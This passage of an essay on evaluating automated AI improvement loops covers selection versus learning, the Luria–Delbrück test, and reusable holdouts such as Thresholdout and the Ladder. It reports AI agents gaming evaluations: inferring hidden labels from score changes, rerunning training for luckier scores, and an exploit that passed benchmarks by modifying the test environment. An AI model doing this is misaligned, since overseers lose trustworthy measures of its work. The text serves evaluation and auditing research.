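Human readers then rate the first and last essays on a ten-point scale, without knowing where each essay came from. Their ratings rise by 0.8 points in the frozen version and by 0.9 in the full loop. The advice file therefore adds 0.5 points to the judge's ratings but only 0.1 to the readers', so most of what the system learned raises the judge's scores without improving the essays for readers. Much more of the gain from selection appears in the readers' ratings, which rise by 0.8 points compared with 1.1 for the judge's.

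This reading assumes that a point means the same to the judge and the readers. In the frozen version, the readers' scores rose about 0.73 points for each point the judge's scores rose. At that rate, the 0.5 points the advice file added to the judge's scores should have come with about 0.36 points from the readers, but their scores rose only 0.1. Readers using a uniformly narrower range of marks can't explain both results. Readers being reluctant to give high marks could explain them, because the full loop's essays are nearer the top of the scale.

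The split also depends on the frozen version's revisions neither improving nor harming essays on average. If they improve essays, some of the 1.1 points came from ordinary revision instead of selection. The same judge must give the fresh grades in both versions, under the same conditions.

A difference of 0.1 takes many runs to measure. If the readers' ratings vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten runs of each version give a 95% interval from about −0.34 to 0.54, so the advice file could have raised the readers' ratings as much as it raised the judge's. With a hundred runs of each, the interval narrows to about −0.04 to 0.24.

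The amounts also depend on the order in which the experimenters remove things. Suppose they add two versions that keep revisions at random.

| Average fresh score | Advice file locked | Advice file in use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random revision | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Keep the best revision | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The advice file adds 0.2 points without selection and 0.5 with it, so 0.3 points depend on having both. The earlier split credited those 0.3 points to the change in the system. Measuring the file's effect before adding selection would instead credit 0.2 points to the system and 1.4 to selection. Both splits are valid, but the earlier one uses the file's effect with selection and the other uses its effect without selection.

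Even the 0.5 may not be learning as defined here, because the advice might apply only to essays about school uniforms. To find out, the experimenters would have the model write one essay on each of many new topics, with and without the file.

### The fluctuation test

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1940s. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, it kills nearly all of them, but a resistant strain often grows back. Some researchers believed that contact with the virus made a few cells resistant, which would be closer to learning. Others believed that chance mutations had already made those cells resistant and the virus only killed the rest, so that resistance spread through selection of existing variants.

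Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, pointed out that retesting the survivors could not settle the question, because their offspring would be resistant on either view. Luria and Delbrück instead measured how much the number of survivors varied between cultures grown separately. Similarly, examining a loop's winning output doesn't show how the loop arrived at it.

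If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving when the virus arrives, so the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If mutations cause resistance, the number of survivors depends heavily on when the mutations occur, because a cell that mutates early leaves many resistant descendants.

Suppose each cell has a chance $\mu$ of mutating in each generation, and the culture ends with $N$ cells. It had $N/2^j$ cells $j$ generations before the end, and a mutation at that point leaves $2^j$ resistant cells. That generation's expected contribution to the final count is

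$$\mu\,\frac{N}{2^j}\times 2^j = \mu N$$

while its contribution to the variance is roughly

$$\mu\,\frac{N}{2^j}\times (2^j)^2 = \mu N\,2^j$$

Each generation's mutations contribute equally to the average, but earlier mutations add far more variance. Those ten generations before the end add about a thousand times as much as those in the last generation. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player put in but occasionally pays a jackpot. Their counts varied so much from day to day that the experiments seemed unreliable until they realized that the mutation hypothesis predicted this variation.

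Greenspan and Kukan (2024) report in *Historical Highlight* that the variance between small parallel cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. In three experiments in which Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single large culture, the variances were only 15, 27 and 3.8. Sampling and counting therefore could not explain the large differences between cultures, and Luria and Delbrück concluded that the mutations had occurred before exposure to the virus.

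The experiment tested each explanation on its own, but both processes could have been at work. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (2017), Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues reanalyzed the two largest experiments, with 100 and 87 cultures. They confirmed that resistance caused by the virus could not by itself explain the data. But a model that combined it with earlier mutations did about as well as a model with mutations alone, after a penalty for the combined model's extra complexity. For one of the two experiments, neither model fitted the data well.

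The choice of bacteria mattered too. Some bacteria have CRISPR-Cas, a defense system that lets them acquire immunity to a virus. According to Greenspan and Kukan, the strain in the 1943 experiments had no working version of it, apparently by chance. With another strain, the results might have been much less clear.

### Parallel runs of a loop

A researcher can start twenty copies of a loop from the same state and compare the results. If progress depends on rare discoveries that later cycles build on, a few runs should do far better than the rest. If the scorer's comments push every run in the same direction, for example by always asking for more statistics, the runs should end up more alike.

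The spread can't distinguish selection from learning, though, because learning can depend on early luck too. Suppose a model has two equally good methods of writing an essay and starts with one stored example of each. In each cycle it picks a method with probability equal to that method's share of the stored examples, then stores the new essay. After many cycles, each method's share is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. The stored examples change how the model writes, so it has learned, but what it learned depended mostly on its first few picks. Similar early luck may have made the three lines of disk-space models diverge.

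A small spread between runs isn't proof of learning either, because selection from many draws also gives similar results each time. If a frozen generator writes a hundred independent essays in each run, the best score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.43, compared with 1 for a single essay. The biological test worked because each hypothesis implied a definite prediction about the spread, but most loops are too complicated to derive such predictions.

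Parallel runs still help show whether a rise is repeatable, and a form of cheating that appears in most of them probably comes from the setup. They also give the margin of error for comparing loops. Cheng and colleagues repeated each experiment three times on ten computer-systems problems. On one task, in which groups of AI agents cooperate to write programs, they listed OpenEvolve as the best of the three programs using GPT-5. OpenEvolve scored 0.333 with a spread of 0.15, and GEPA scored 0.290 with almost no spread, so three runs can't establish that OpenEvolve is better.

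Branching a single run would reproduce the biological control better. The experimenter stops one run halfway, makes ten copies of everything it carries over, and lets them continue separately. If the copies end with similar results while runs from the original start differ widely, something in the first half fixed the outcome. Giving some copies only the saved drafts, and others only the weights or notes, would show where the cause was stored.

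### How a held-out check wears out

If a developer runs a held-out check after every cycle and keeps the version that does best on it, the check becomes another scorer. This also happens, more slowly, if the developer uses the check only to decide when to stop or which settings to try next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple bound on the damage. Suppose that for any one candidate, chosen without looking at the check, the chance of an error larger than $\tau$ is at most $\beta$. If the earlier results fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each could lead to a different next candidate. Adding up the chances gives

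$$\Pr(\text{error} > \tau) \;\le\; 2^k\beta$$

For a check with 2,000 independent tasks, a standard inequality bounds the probability of an error larger than 0.05 at $\beta \approx 0.00009$, or 0.009%. The bound rises to 0.3% after five yes-or-no results and 9% after ten. After fourteen, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The check may lose reliability much more slowly in practice, because the bound covers the worst way of using the results.

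Reusing a held-out set can inflate its scores substantially even when the data contain nothing to find. In a simulation, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the label better than a coin toss. They used 10,000 examples for training and held out another 10,000. A simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored more than 63% on the held-out set but was right only half the time on fresh data, because the held-out set had been used to choose the variables.

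### The reusable holdout

The obvious remedy is to collect new held-out data for every decision, which can be expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead limit how much each result reveals. Their method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns little more than that they were close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before it stops answering altogether. The method also adds noise to the threshold so that no one can locate it exactly.

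Suppose the threshold is 0.04. A candidate that scores 0.70 in training and 0.69 on the held-out data gets the answer 0.70. A candidate that scores 0.80 in training and 0.71 on the held-out data gets an answer near 0.71 and uses up part of the budget. A developer whose candidates rarely overfit can therefore ask many questions.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Both simulations used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires, so they show that the method can work in practice, but not that it always will.

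Thresholdout detects only overfitting to a particular set of examples. If the same judge grades the training essays and the held-out essays, and it overrates statistics in both, the two averages will rise together. The method will show little difference between them, even though the essays may be no better.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method displays a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. If the best so far is 0.70 and the margin is 0.01, a submission that scores 0.704 is shown as 0.70, and one that scores 0.72 is shown as 0.72. With scores between 0 and 1, however many submissions arrive, the displayed score can change only about a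 hundred times, which limits the information that leaks out.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tests its scoring method against an attack that takes no skill at the task. A participant submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score at least half, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission tends to agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 random submissions, the combined answers would appear about 57% accurate on an ordinary leaderboard but would be no better than chance on new examples. Some agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study similarly worked out hidden labels from changes in their scores.

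On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from such an attack can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is now the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden examples. The Ladder keeps it to roughly

$$\left(\frac{\ln k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

apart from a constant factor, so the number of submissions matters much less. The constants are large, however. With a margin of 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, the proof needs about 50,000 hidden examples before it can say anything about keeping the error within 0.1. Few checks on AI agents are that large. In the simulated attack, a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin had only a small error with 4,000 labels, so the proof is probably much too pessimistic for ordinary use.

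The method also depends on who counts as one participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound on the hidden data needed, which grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team of agents that pool their results resembles one participant with many accounts, so it is safer to use a single Ladder for the whole team, which shows a new score only when that score beats the team's best.

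Repeated use of a held-out set does not always cause serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt applied their method, the Ladder, to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting. They suggest one reason is that people who use a held-out set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already doing what the Ladder does. Agents that respond to every small change in a score don't have this protection.

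### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects mostly rely on simpler precautions. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes verifiers, programs that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. Before improving the system in a loop, they divided the tasks into a fit set, a validation set and a third set held back for testing. The loop tried each change on the fit and validation sets and kept it only if the system's verdicts agreed better with the official ones on the validation set. An automatic check also rejected changes that mentioned a particular task or benchmark.

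The loop kept four changes in 32 rounds, which alone is weak evidence of progress. Even if all 32 changes and the original had been equally good, about three changes would have set a new best because of noise in the validation scores.

Better evidence comes from two benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues added after they settled the design. The researchers measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Veritas is the coding agent OpenCode with three additions, so OpenCode alone is a natural comparison.

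| Benchmark | Role in the design | OpenCode alone | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Used during design | 0.563 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Used during design | 0.678 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | Added afterwards | 0.336 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science | Added afterwards | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The average gain was 0.13 on the benchmarks used during design and 0.10 on the new ones, so most of it carried over. This result is only weak evidence about the loop itself, because people designed most of the additions and only two of the four changes the loop kept affected these benchmarks.

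Another common precaution is to separate the generator from the scorer. In Veritas, the code that generates verifiers never loads the code that scores them, so the correct verdicts cannot reach the agent. Telling the agent not to look at the verdicts would be a much weaker safeguard. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known programming benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

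Official tests can also be wrong without any tampering. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified had passed a review by 93 developers, but 26 of the tasks still had tests that accepted incorrect solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the official verifiers before relying on them. A verifier had to accept a known correct solution, reject some incorrect ones and give the same verdicts in three runs. They also removed one of the verifier's checks to see whether its verdict on any of their sample solutions changed. If none changed, those samples could not show whether that check worked.

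Cheng and colleagues recommend varied test sets and advise against feedback so detailed that the loop fits its solution to particular test cases. The right level of detail is hard to choose, because the same details help an agent find and fix real mistakes.

Audits of automated research need to cover the process as well as the result. Some of Anthropic's agents reran the same training to get a luckier score. Fresh scoring would remove the benefit of doing this, but only the record of the run shows that an agent tried it. These records can be too long for anyone to read in full, and an auditor who already believes that the run went well may look only for confirmation. It would help if the auditor searched for specific signs, such as nearly identical submissions or attempts to read the scoring code, without having seen the final score.

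Auditors can also copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what it is trying to achieve, without disturbing the original agent. The answer may be false, so auditors need to compare it with what the agent submitted. If the copy describes a plan to test a new method, but the agent's last ten submissions differ only in their random seeds, the submissions are the better evidence.
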